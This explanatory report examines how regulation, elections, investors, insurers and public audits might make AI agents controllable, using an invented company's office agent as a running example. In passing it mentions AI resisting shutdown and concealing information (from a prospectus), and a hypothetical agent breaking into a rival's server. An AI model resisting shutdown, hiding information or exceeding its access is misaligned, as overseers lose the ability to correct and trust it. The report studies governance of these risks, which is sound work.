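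The approval step doesn't qualify the agent for an exemption, because Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes. To qualify, Larkfield would have to build the restriction into the agent much more deeply or narrow the range of its tasks.

Even without an exemption, strict liability could persuade Larkfield to add the approval step. Suppose the expert agent causes a $50,000 loss once in every 10,000 tasks, or an average of $5 a task. If customers can prove fault in only one case in ten, Larkfield pays 50 cents a task under the ordinary rule and $5 under strict liability. Suppose an approval step would prevent 80% of the losses but make each task worth $2 less to customers. Larkfield would leave the step out under the ordinary rule, where it saves the company 40 cents a task, but add it under strict liability, where it saves $4.

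The exemptions also cause a problem in this invented example. If Larkfield limits the agent to bookkeeping, it returns to the ordinary rule, pays 50 cents a task and again has little reason to add the approval step. Aguirre's audits would have to catch the danger instead.

Liability is a poor way to prevent the largest disasters. If Larkfield is worth $100 million, an accident costing $200 million would bankrupt it, and so would one costing $10 billion. The company therefore has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Personal liability for executives helps a little. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, and values it mainly because legislators could introduce it while they build a proper regulator.

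### What the law requires in December 2026

No law in Europe or the United States yet follows Aguirre's scheme. Some of the main existing measures give people control of a system, while others only make developers manage and disclose risks.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Applies from December 2027 | Human control, but only in listed high-risk uses |
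| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | In use, but voluntary | Risk management, including the risk of losing control |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure and incident reports |
| US federal standards for agents | Voluntary guidance, still developing | Risk management |

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a controllable product. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page summarises. According to SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*, the people in charge must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust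 a machine too much.

But whether Article 14 applies depends on what a system is for, not on how independently it acts. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Larkfield's agent could spend all night writing an economic report with nobody watching and fall outside the list, but ranking job applicants would put it on the list even if a recruiter checked every ranking. A customer who repurposes a general office agent to sort CVs can take on the provider's legal duties, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

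Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions media reports of lobbying by large American and European technology companies. Legislators did not change the wording of Article 14, so opponents gained time but did not weaken the rule. Because of the delay, nobody can yet show whether the rule changes products.

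Enforcing Article 14 will be hard. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), regulators lack clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause people to over-rely on those systems. Larkfield could warn about over-reliance in its manual and supply a well-designed override button, but a customer could still give one recruiter 2,000 applications to approve in an eight-hour day, or about 14 seconds each.

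Critics conclude that human oversight rules can provide legal cover without control, which is a good reason to test what overseers achieve. An inspector could plant known errors and count how many the recruiter catches, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest for agents generally. The criticism applies less to the off-switch requirement, because an inspector can test the switch by pressing it.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must assess several large-scale risks, including loss of control, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. They must hold back a model that exceeds their limits, but they largely set those limits themselves. According to Mills, the EU's AI Office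 gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The code makes developers consider the dangers of autonomy, but it doesn't reserve any particular decision for a human.

American state laws require less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, explains that SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have copied it. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes New York's RAISE Act similarly. A developer can comply with these laws and still sell a completely unattended agent. The laws are useful to campaigners anyway, because a company that has to report a loss of control can't keep it secret, and the report may support the case for a stronger law.

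At the federal level, WilmerHale expects the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to produce more specific guidance for agents. NIST can't make companies follow its guidance, but a legislature can later require it, and customers can write it into contracts. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026).

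### How influence reaches officials

Most legislators cannot judge whether an agent is likely to escape its operators' control, so they rely on experts. Testimony from people who build the systems carries particular weight. Officials also need evidence that companies would rather not publish. House Democratic leaders have asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

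Standards bodies make less visible decisions. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how many decisions a person may review in an hour, and technical standards could settle such questions. Large companies can afford to send engineers to committee meetings for years, but few campaign groups can. Aguirre's scheme has a similar weakness. He wants groups of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies, to define terms such as "passive", and Larkfield would have an obvious interest in a generous definition. The delay to Article 14 also shows that a slow committee can postpone a law.

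Constituents can act more directly on local questions. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. They had no comparable vote on autonomous agents.

The AI industry has also spent heavily on elections, on both sides of the argument. Most of the money went through two networks of super PACs, which are American campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan puts AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

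| | Leading the Future (industry) | Public First (pro-safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, with state laws left in place |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic ($40 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
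| General election spending | About $10 million | $1.1 million by 26 October |
| Record in primaries by July | 25 of its 26 candidates won | 10 of its 11 candidates won |

The New Republic reported the figure for Anthropic, and CNBC reported the primary records. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) gives the general election figure for Public First, citing an analysis by The Intercept. It adds that Anthropic gave millions to a Public First non-profit on condition that the money not go towards elections, so the company's donations don't measure campaign spending.

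Both networks could choose candidates who were likely to win anyway, so their high success rates don't prove that they influenced voters. The contest over Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was Leading the Future's first target, is more informative. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found that the attention initially helped his campaign. Bores lost by about four points to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and benefited from $10 million spent by a group backed by Michael Bloomberg. The industry network therefore defeated an author of a law it disliked without replacing him with an opponent of regulation.

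Political spending may have more effect on politicians who are never targeted than on those who are. If a legislator sees $8 million spent against Bores and quietly drops a bill on AI agents, that effect won't show up in election results.

### What the midterms changed

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the result. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. But the roundup cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

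That exit poll is hard to interpret because its wording combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for reasons such as electricity bills. In an earlier survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Hashim's conclusion seems safer, but a politician who believes AI decided the election may act on that belief even if it is false.

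WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on how companies test and monitor their models. It also predicts bills on incident reporting and "kill switches", and thinks Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws. Hashim suspects that Congress will pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, and he thinks strict liability for developers may be possible.

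The draft CLAIM Act, as summarized by the National Law Review, would hold developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. If Larkfield's agent broke into a rival's server to find data for a report, Larkfield would be liable much as if an employee had done it. Aguirre's scheme has a tougher rule for more autonomous systems, but the summary of the draft includes no such rule.

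Even with their new majority, Democrats need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which a minority can use to block most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Jones Walker predicts friction more than sweeping reform, and the National Law Review warns that many proposals may fail before the 2028 election.

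Hashim replies that a badly beaten president might change his mind, and that AI companies are already toning down their opposition. This is possible, but his forecast of an approval law within months depends on several people changing their behavior. A kill-switch law looks easier to pass, and Larkfield would have to do very little to comply because its agent already has an off-switch.

### Why would AI companies ask for rules?

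On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the United Nations Security Council for safeguards on the technology they build. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Associated Press, *Tech Leaders to UN*, 2026). Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to develop ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control.

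The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, responded that governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right", according to Free Press Journal (2026). He promised to put AI controls at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said concerns about AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it through new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony" and called for more open-source models.

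The executives' request may be sincere. An executive whose firm would fall behind if it moved first, as in the earlier example of two competing firms, could want a rule for everyone while continuing to race. Anthropic has also spent money on its position, giving $40 million to an organisation that supports stricter regulation.

The sceptical explanation is that asking for rules carries little risk and can be profitable. A large developer can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor can't, and a public warning about danger also advertises how powerful the product is. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, so the executives were unlikely to face binding rules soon. Aguirre observes that companies often claim to support reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose any particular law. He cites SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill he considers quite undemanding.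 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, though Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Support for a specific, burdensome rule would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the law required little new of the company, which already published a safety framework. Its support for a rule requiring human approval of important steps in AI research would be far more persuasive, since its models already write most of its code. None of Amodei's three requests to the Council would clearly require such approval. Campaigners can accept a company's help without settling its motives, but they need to read the exact rule it is offering to support.

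### Autonomous weapons

Weapons are the clearest case in which officials are trying to regulate autonomy itself. A drone flown by a soldier and one that picks its own target might carry the same explosive, but they differ morally and legally in who decided to attack. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist quoted by Free Press Journal, wants people to ask who allowed the weapon to choose its own targets, what limits it had and who is accountable afterwards.

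On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

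The talks show that governments can discuss autonomy without first agreeing on how intelligent a system is. They can also focus on one decision, whether to attack a person or object. An office agent makes hundreds of smaller decisions, but legislators could pick out a few that deserve the same treatment, such as spending money, deleting records or contacting people outside the company.

The timetable is less encouraging, since governments talked for 13 years before agreeing to begin drafting. The talks started about five years before OpenAI released its first GPT model. Meanwhile, the technology reached the battlefield. Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, told reporters that in August 2026 a Russian drone apparently using AI selected its own target and killed three Ukrainians.

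Public opinion wasn't the main obstacle to a ban, because fully autonomous lethal force was so unpopular in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. If governments that expect a military advantage can resist a ban on such an unpopular weapon, public opposition may not be enough to stop the development of more autonomous general-purpose AI.

### Innovation and competition with China

The usual objection to regulation is that it slows innovation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the EU's delay only postponed the problem. EU legislators partly agree, describing compliance in their amending law as more burdensome than expected. Aguirre replies that good regulation changes the direction of innovation rather than the amount. That may be true of a rule that rewards better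 oversight tools, but he offers no measurements to support the general claim.

The expense of complying would burden start-ups more than large developers. If a safety case costs $2 million, a frontier developer will barely notice, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank might abandon its product. Aguirre's exemption for small models would spare many start-ups this expense, although it would also leave some small, highly autonomous agents under the ordinary liability rule.

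Leading the Future emphasises competition with China. Its leaders said in January 2026 that legislators couldn't afford distractions "that would cause us to fall behind", according to HR NEWS. This is a serious objection to a cap on computing power that only the United States adopts. China could keep training larger models, and the United States would give up a lead without making the world much safer.

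Aguirre tries to deal with this by making the pause conditional. The United States would stop the largest training runs, negotiate with China and other countries, and warn that it might resume if they refused to follow. He wants an international agency to verify the agreement, with chips reporting their use directly to it. Chinese and American officials have so far discussed a much more modest step, a possible system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

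The objection is much weaker against rules for products. If American law required human approval before an office agent spent money, a Chinese company selling agents to American customers would have to comply too. Larkfield could still train an equally capable model and sell a less restricted version abroad. It might lose some sales to foreign rivals if customers elsewhere disliked the approval step, but the United States could give its citizens more control without giving up its lead in AI.

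## Can investors push companies towards controllable products?

Investors can refuse to fund a company, which gives them more direct influence over it than voters or outside scientists have. So far they have seldom used that influence to ask for human control. In *The 2026 Proxy Season*, Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026) counted 20 shareholder proposals about AI at American companies, and none of those that had come to a vote won a majority. In November, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history, although the overseer of New York City's pension funds and an investor group had asked for a delay.

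### What investors can do, and when

An investor has the most influence when a company badly needs cash. Larkfield, the imaginary seller of an unattended office agent, would first seek money from venture capital funds. A fund could invest on condition that the agent asks for approval before spending money, and take a board seat to make sure Larkfield complies. If Larkfield has only one offer, it will probably agree.

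Once Larkfield is growing quickly, another fund will offer it the same money without the condition. When Larkfield later sells shares to the public, pension funds can refuse to buy them, but their refusal matters only if too few other investors want the shares.

After that sale, investors mostly trade Larkfield's shares with one another. A fund that sells in protest takes no money from the company, because another investor buys the shares. But if enough funds sell, the share price may fall, which makes it more expensive for Larkfield to raise money later and annoys employees who own shares.

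Shareholders who stay can talk to directors in private, which leaves little evidence for anyone else to examine. They can file a shareholder proposal, which goes to a vote at the annual meeting but usually doesn't bind the company even if it passes. They can also vote against directors, who may care more about keeping their seats than about a non-binding request. Shareholders rarely do this. Directors of technology companies received average support of 94.3% in 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

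### What shareholders voted on in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta receive most of the AI proposals in the American market. In 2026 the number at these three companies reached double digits for the first time, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, describes these results:

| What the proposal asked for | Support |
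|---|---|
| A report on whether AI and data centres will stop the company meeting its emissions targets | Amazon 18.4%, Alphabet 7.4%, Meta 6.9% |
| A report on the risks of using outside data improperly to build AI | Alphabet 12.3%, Meta 10.2% |
| Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | Alphabet 3.7% |
| An advisory council on AI focused on workers | Amazon 0.001% |

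None of these proposals would have given users more control over an AI agent. The first two asked for disclosure, and the others asked for changes in who discusses AI inside the company. Zepralka and colleagues found proposals at other companies on misinformation, military uses of AI and the effect of automation on workers. The last two topics come closest to autonomy, but a company could publish a thorough report on job losses and still remove every approval step from its products.

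Average support for AI proposals at the three companies has also fallen, from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Shareholders may have lost interest, or the proposals may have become less attractive, since different groups file different requests each year. The proposal on outside data returned in almost the same form and received nearly the same support as the year before.

All ten shareholder proposals at Meta failed in May. In Meta's preliminary results, the proposal on AI data received about 10% of votes, while about 27% favoured an annual vote on executive pay (Barchart, 2026). UAO Research (2026), a service for large investors, wrote that the strongest AI proposal received about 27% and treated this as a sign of rising support, but that figure appears to belong to the executive pay proposal.

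In 2024, more than 36% of votes at Apple supported a request for a report on the company's use of AI, according to Grogan-Fenn (2026) in *Apple Shareholders Stunted*. This is the highest support for an AI proposal in these records. Apple's shareholders had no AI proposal to vote on in 2026.

A proposal on autonomy would probably get less support than the 36% at Apple, where shareholders were asking only for information. Glass Lewis concludes that shareholders are reluctant to overrule a board unless somebody has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Many would consider a rule that Larkfield's agent must ask before sending an email to be a matter for managers.

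### How far can a proposal get against a founder?

Apple has no controlling founder, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can single-handedly defeat any ordinary proposal at Meta. He owns about 14% of the company but casts about 61% of the votes, because his special shares carry ten votes each. A proposal he votes against can therefore get at most about 39% support.

If a founder holds a share *f* of the votes, everyone else holds 1 − *f*. We can calculate outsiders' support for a proposal by dividing its total support by 1 − *f*. Using Glass Lewis' more exact figure of 60.8% for Meta, outsiders hold 39.2%, so 10.2% support for the AI data proposal means that about 26% of outside votes favoured it. Alphabet's founders hold 52.9%, which leaves outsiders with 47.1%, so the same proposal's 12.3% support there also comes to about 26% of outside votes.

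This assumes that everyone votes, but holders of just over 92% of Meta's voting power took part in the meeting. If the missing 8% were all outsiders, the outsiders who did vote could have given the proposal at most about 34% of the vote, and roughly 30% of their votes favoured it. Outside shareholders were therefore more interested in AI data than the headline figure suggests, but most still didn't want the report.

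Voting against a director at Meta is no more effective if Zuckerberg supports that director. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest investors, objected to the reappointment of John Elkann, but every nominee received at least 82% of the vote. UAO Research argues that a public objection from such a fund does a board some harm even when the fund loses the vote. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the objection changed any of Meta's AI products.

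Anthropic's founders have a different arrangement with much the same result. Through a company, the seven co-founders hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote, no matter how many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. *Anthropic IPO* (2026), an opinion piece in The Business Times, adds that a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors.

Founder control also protects a cautious company from impatient investors. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026)). Outside shareholders would not have the votes to stop him if they thought this too slow, or to hold him to the promise.

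Founders and staff still have reasons to watch the share price. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Legal experts told NPR that founders and shareholders could together dissolve the trust, for instance in a dispute over whether to delay a risky model for more tests. All seven founders would have to approve the change.

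### The regulator steps back

A shareholder proposal that has no chance of passing can still embarrass a company, but only if it reaches the ballot. Under Rule 14a-8, American companies generally have to include shareholders' proposals in their voting papers. A company that wanted to leave one out used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, whether it had legal grounds to do so. If the staff agreed that it did, they would promise not to recommend action against the company.

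In November 2025, SEC staff announced they would stop giving their views on nearly all such requests for the 2026 season, citing a lack of resources after a government shutdown. Companies still had to notify the SEC and the shareholder, but they could decide for themselves, at the risk of a lawsuit.

Amazon, for example, tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals in 2025. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. At Apple, the advocacy group Tulipshare withdrew a proposal on how AI and data centres might affect the company's energy strategy after Apple objected that it amounted to micromanagement. Companies could easily raise the same objection to a proposal that specified which actions an AI agent must submit for approval.

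Zepralka and colleagues found that companies still excluded proposals at about the usual rate, and that AI proposals rose from 18 to 20 while total submissions fell by 17%. The larger threat is that, according to Cooley, the SEC staff have since decided to end their responses entirely, and the SEC plans to propose abolishing rule 14a-8 itself. Shareholders might then have to go to court to get a request about AI onto the ballot.

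### The campaign around Anthropic's share sale

Investors had a rare chance to refuse a frontier developer new money in autumn 2026, when Anthropic prepared to go public. On 15 October Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's pension funds, asked the company to delay the offering. Reuters' *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* describes his concerns as safety, governance and the pace of development.

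On 21 October, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, wrote to three of the banks managing the sale, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, urging them to postpone it. On 10 November it advised prospective investors to be cautious. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the group says its criticisms concern the operations and governance of the companies going public. It mentions existential risk, but also lost jobs, surveillance and AI companies' difficulty making an operating profit. These are good reasons for a pension fund to hesitate, but most of them would remain even if Claude, Anthropic's AI model, asked permission before every action.

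The sharpest attack on Anthropic's reputation came on 18 November, the day before trading began. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which states that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories included people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and people who want it to slow down.

In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape control while presenting the same technology to investors as an advantage. They also objected that in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge has a clear basis in Anthropic's prospectus for potential shareholders, which describes a "virtuous cycle" where each version of Claude helps to build the next (Mint,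 *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*).

Anthropic's public defence was more general. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. That explains why Anthropic thinks it should compete, but not why a company in such a race would give up a promise to stop.

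The sale went ahead. Anthropic had earlier moved its target from October to November, but its critics don't appear to have caused the delay. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*, a source told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had chosen the new date before the public argument about safety began, and advisers said it wanted to show investors its third-quarter results.

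Investors pushed back on Anthropic, mainly over money. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some cut their estimate of the company's value from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* reports that in early November their doubts still centred on the price and a falling stock market. Investors therefore had some bargaining power, and they used it to seek cheaper shares.

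Investors asked for seven times as many shares as were available in the sale (Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha, in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*). At face value, this means Anthropic could have lost six-sevenths of the demand and still sold every share. The real margin was probably smaller, because investors often ask for more than they expect to receive. Anthropic and its founders raised $119.5 billion, including a private sale to other investors and the extra shares the banks were allowed to sell, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic slides 9.1% to shrink IPO gain as AI trade unravels*.

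Levine had little money to withhold, since his funds had about $7 million invested in Anthropic, or roughly $2 in every $100,000 they managed. The funds also track the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, so they would automatically become long-term owners once Anthropic joined it, his office told AFP (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*). Anthropic is due to join the index on 14 December (finanzen.at's *Should You Buy Anthropic Stock Before Dec. 14?*, 2026). The funds will therefore have to buy Anthropic shares less than a month after the sale they had asked it not to hold.

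On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. This is closer to what the critics wanted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

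A waiting period changes how the company does research, which goes beyond disclosure. But Claude can resume work on its successor on the fifteenth day, so the company is far from changing course. There is also no good evidence that investors caused the change. Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, before Levine or SOC Investment Group wrote their letters, and Anthropic already had the money by 30 November. Critics outside finance, a researcher's resignation and the company's own fears are all plausible causes.

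### Money and insurance for the alternative

Investors could also help by funding companies that build controllable products. A few have started to, on a tiny scale. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, launched the Safe AI Fund in 2025 to invest about $100,000 each in start-ups working on AI safety. Anthropic's share sale raised enough for more than a million such investments. The C$300 million for Bengio's LawZero is far larger, but it came from governments, which don't expect the returns that venture capitalists do.

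Insurers may have more influence, because they can charge a careless company more. In the earlier liability example, an approval step cut the average loss caused by Larkfield's expert agent from $5 to $1 a task, but made each task worth $2 less to customers. If Larkfield is strictly liable and an insurer adds 30% for its own costs and profit, the premium would be $6.50 a task without the step and $1.30 with it. The step would save Larkfield $5.20 a task in premiums, which is more than the $2 in lost value.

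But Larkfield's insurer can only pass on the liability the law creates, so under the ordinary fault-based rule Larkfield would still leave the step out. The customers' insurers are in a better position. They would bear the losses that customers can't recover from Larkfield, and they could refuse to cover a business that lets an agent move money unsupervised.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which opened in 2025 with $15 million from investors, tries to connect insurance with safety by insuring AI agents that meet a standard it developed. This could lead to better safeguards, but it could also reassure businesses enough to let agents work without a person in charge.

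In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several established insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. An exclusion leaves businesses that buy an AI agent to pay for its mistakes, which may make some of them more careful. But it doesn't show them what to change, as a discount for approval steps would.

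### What worked in other industries

Economists have studied similar pressure on companies for decades. Talking to managers has worked better than selling shares, although it usually fails. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examined 2,152 attempts by one large investor to influence 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. The investor judged 18% of the attempts successful. Some of the companies that changed might have done so anyway, and many of the requests concerned disclosure or how the board was run.

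A study of New York City's pension funds gives better evidence that companies changed their conduct. From 2014, the funds pressed companies, many of them heavy polluters, to let shareholders nominate directors. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) compared the factories of targeted companies with those of similar companies and found that the targeted companies reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions.

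Levine now runs the office that led this campaign, but he would struggle to repeat it at Meta or Anthropic. The right to nominate directors puts pressure on a board only if outsiders have enough votes to elect them. The researchers could also measure pollution because American factories must report it every year, but nobody collects comparable figures on how often companies' AI agents act without approval.

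The evidence for divestment is weaker. Campaigners persuaded many investors to sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, found little visible effect on those companies' share prices. The campaign may still have helped to isolate the South African government politically, an effect that share prices would not show.

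Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, explain why prices move so little. When some investors refuse to buy a share, others need only a slightly better return to buy it. They calculate that investors with more than 80% of all investable wealth would have to take part to raise a company's cost of capital by over one percentage point. Even that increase might not change what AI companies build. If Larkfield expects its accounts-department agent to return 30% a year, it will build the agent whether the money costs 10% or 11%. Berk and van Binsbergen advise investors who want change to buy shares and use their votes. This is sound advice except where a founder holds most of the votes.

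Large funds also have little incentive to make the effort, as legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst have argued. Suppose a fund owns 5% of Larkfield and could prevent a $100 million accident by spending $1 million on talks with Larkfield's directors. The fund's clients would save $5 million. But if the fund manager charges a yearly fee of 0.1% of assets, it would earn only an extra $5,000 a year.

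### Do investors want autonomy?

For now, autonomy is part of what AI investors are paying for. Anthropic's coding agent helped it win over large businesses, and by the end of October the company's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. At the meeting where Meta's shareholders rejected the AI data report, Zuckerberg listed personal and business agents among the company's main opportunities. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety commitments could slow it down relative to rivals.

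Investors don't want autonomy for its own sake, however, and may turn against it if agents start to cost them money. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. If an agent emptied customers' accounts, a large lawsuit could do more to change investors' minds than another shareholder proposal. Funds that own shares in the whole market have another reason to worry, because they also own many of the companies an agent might damage.

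There are small signs that investors will tolerate some caution. Before the sale, existing investors in Anthropic said slower releases would not hurt its near-term earnings. Its shares were about 8% higher on the morning of 30 November, when Amodei announced the waiting period and the delayed model. Many things affect a share price on any given day, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster. They might react differently if Anthropic cancelled the model.

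Going public has also made Anthropic disclose more, without a campaign. About 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its prospectus cover risks, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that these risks include models that "resist shutdown" or conceal information. Companies have a legal reason to be frank in a prospectus, since investors can sue them for hiding risks.

*Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, suggests building on this. After a series of accounting scandals, the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers to assess their companies' financial controls and many companies to have an independent auditor check them. Lawmakers could require the same for the controls on AI agents, and shareholders would have a selfish reason to support it. But the auditor would check only whether the controls worked, not whether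 the project was wise. Larkfield could pass the audit because its off-switch worked, and still keep building its unattended accounts department.

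## Do public audits and rankings change what developers do?

Auditors and rankers can try to influence companies without owning shares or having legal powers. They test or grade companies, publish the results by name, and hope that customers, journalists, investors and officials react. The best evidence that this works comes from facial analysis software, where three companies greatly reduced a bias within about seven months of learning about an audit. Rankings of AI developers have mostly changed what companies publish. No ranker has yet tested whether people can direct, correct and stop the AI agents on sale.

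### The Gender Shades audit

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* reports that the worst product got more than one in three darker-skinned women wrong, when a coin toss would get half wrong. The best product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

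Buolamwini and Gebru then followed a practice from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately to the company before making it public. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. *The New York Times* named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the full results at a conference two weeks later. Because three competitors were named at once, any company that did nothing risked looking worse than a rival that had fixed its product.

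Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference in error rates between the group each product handled worst and the group it handled best:

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
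|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos (not named) | No test | 6.6% | No test | 22.5 points |
| Amazon (not named) | No test | 8.7% | No test | 31.4 points |

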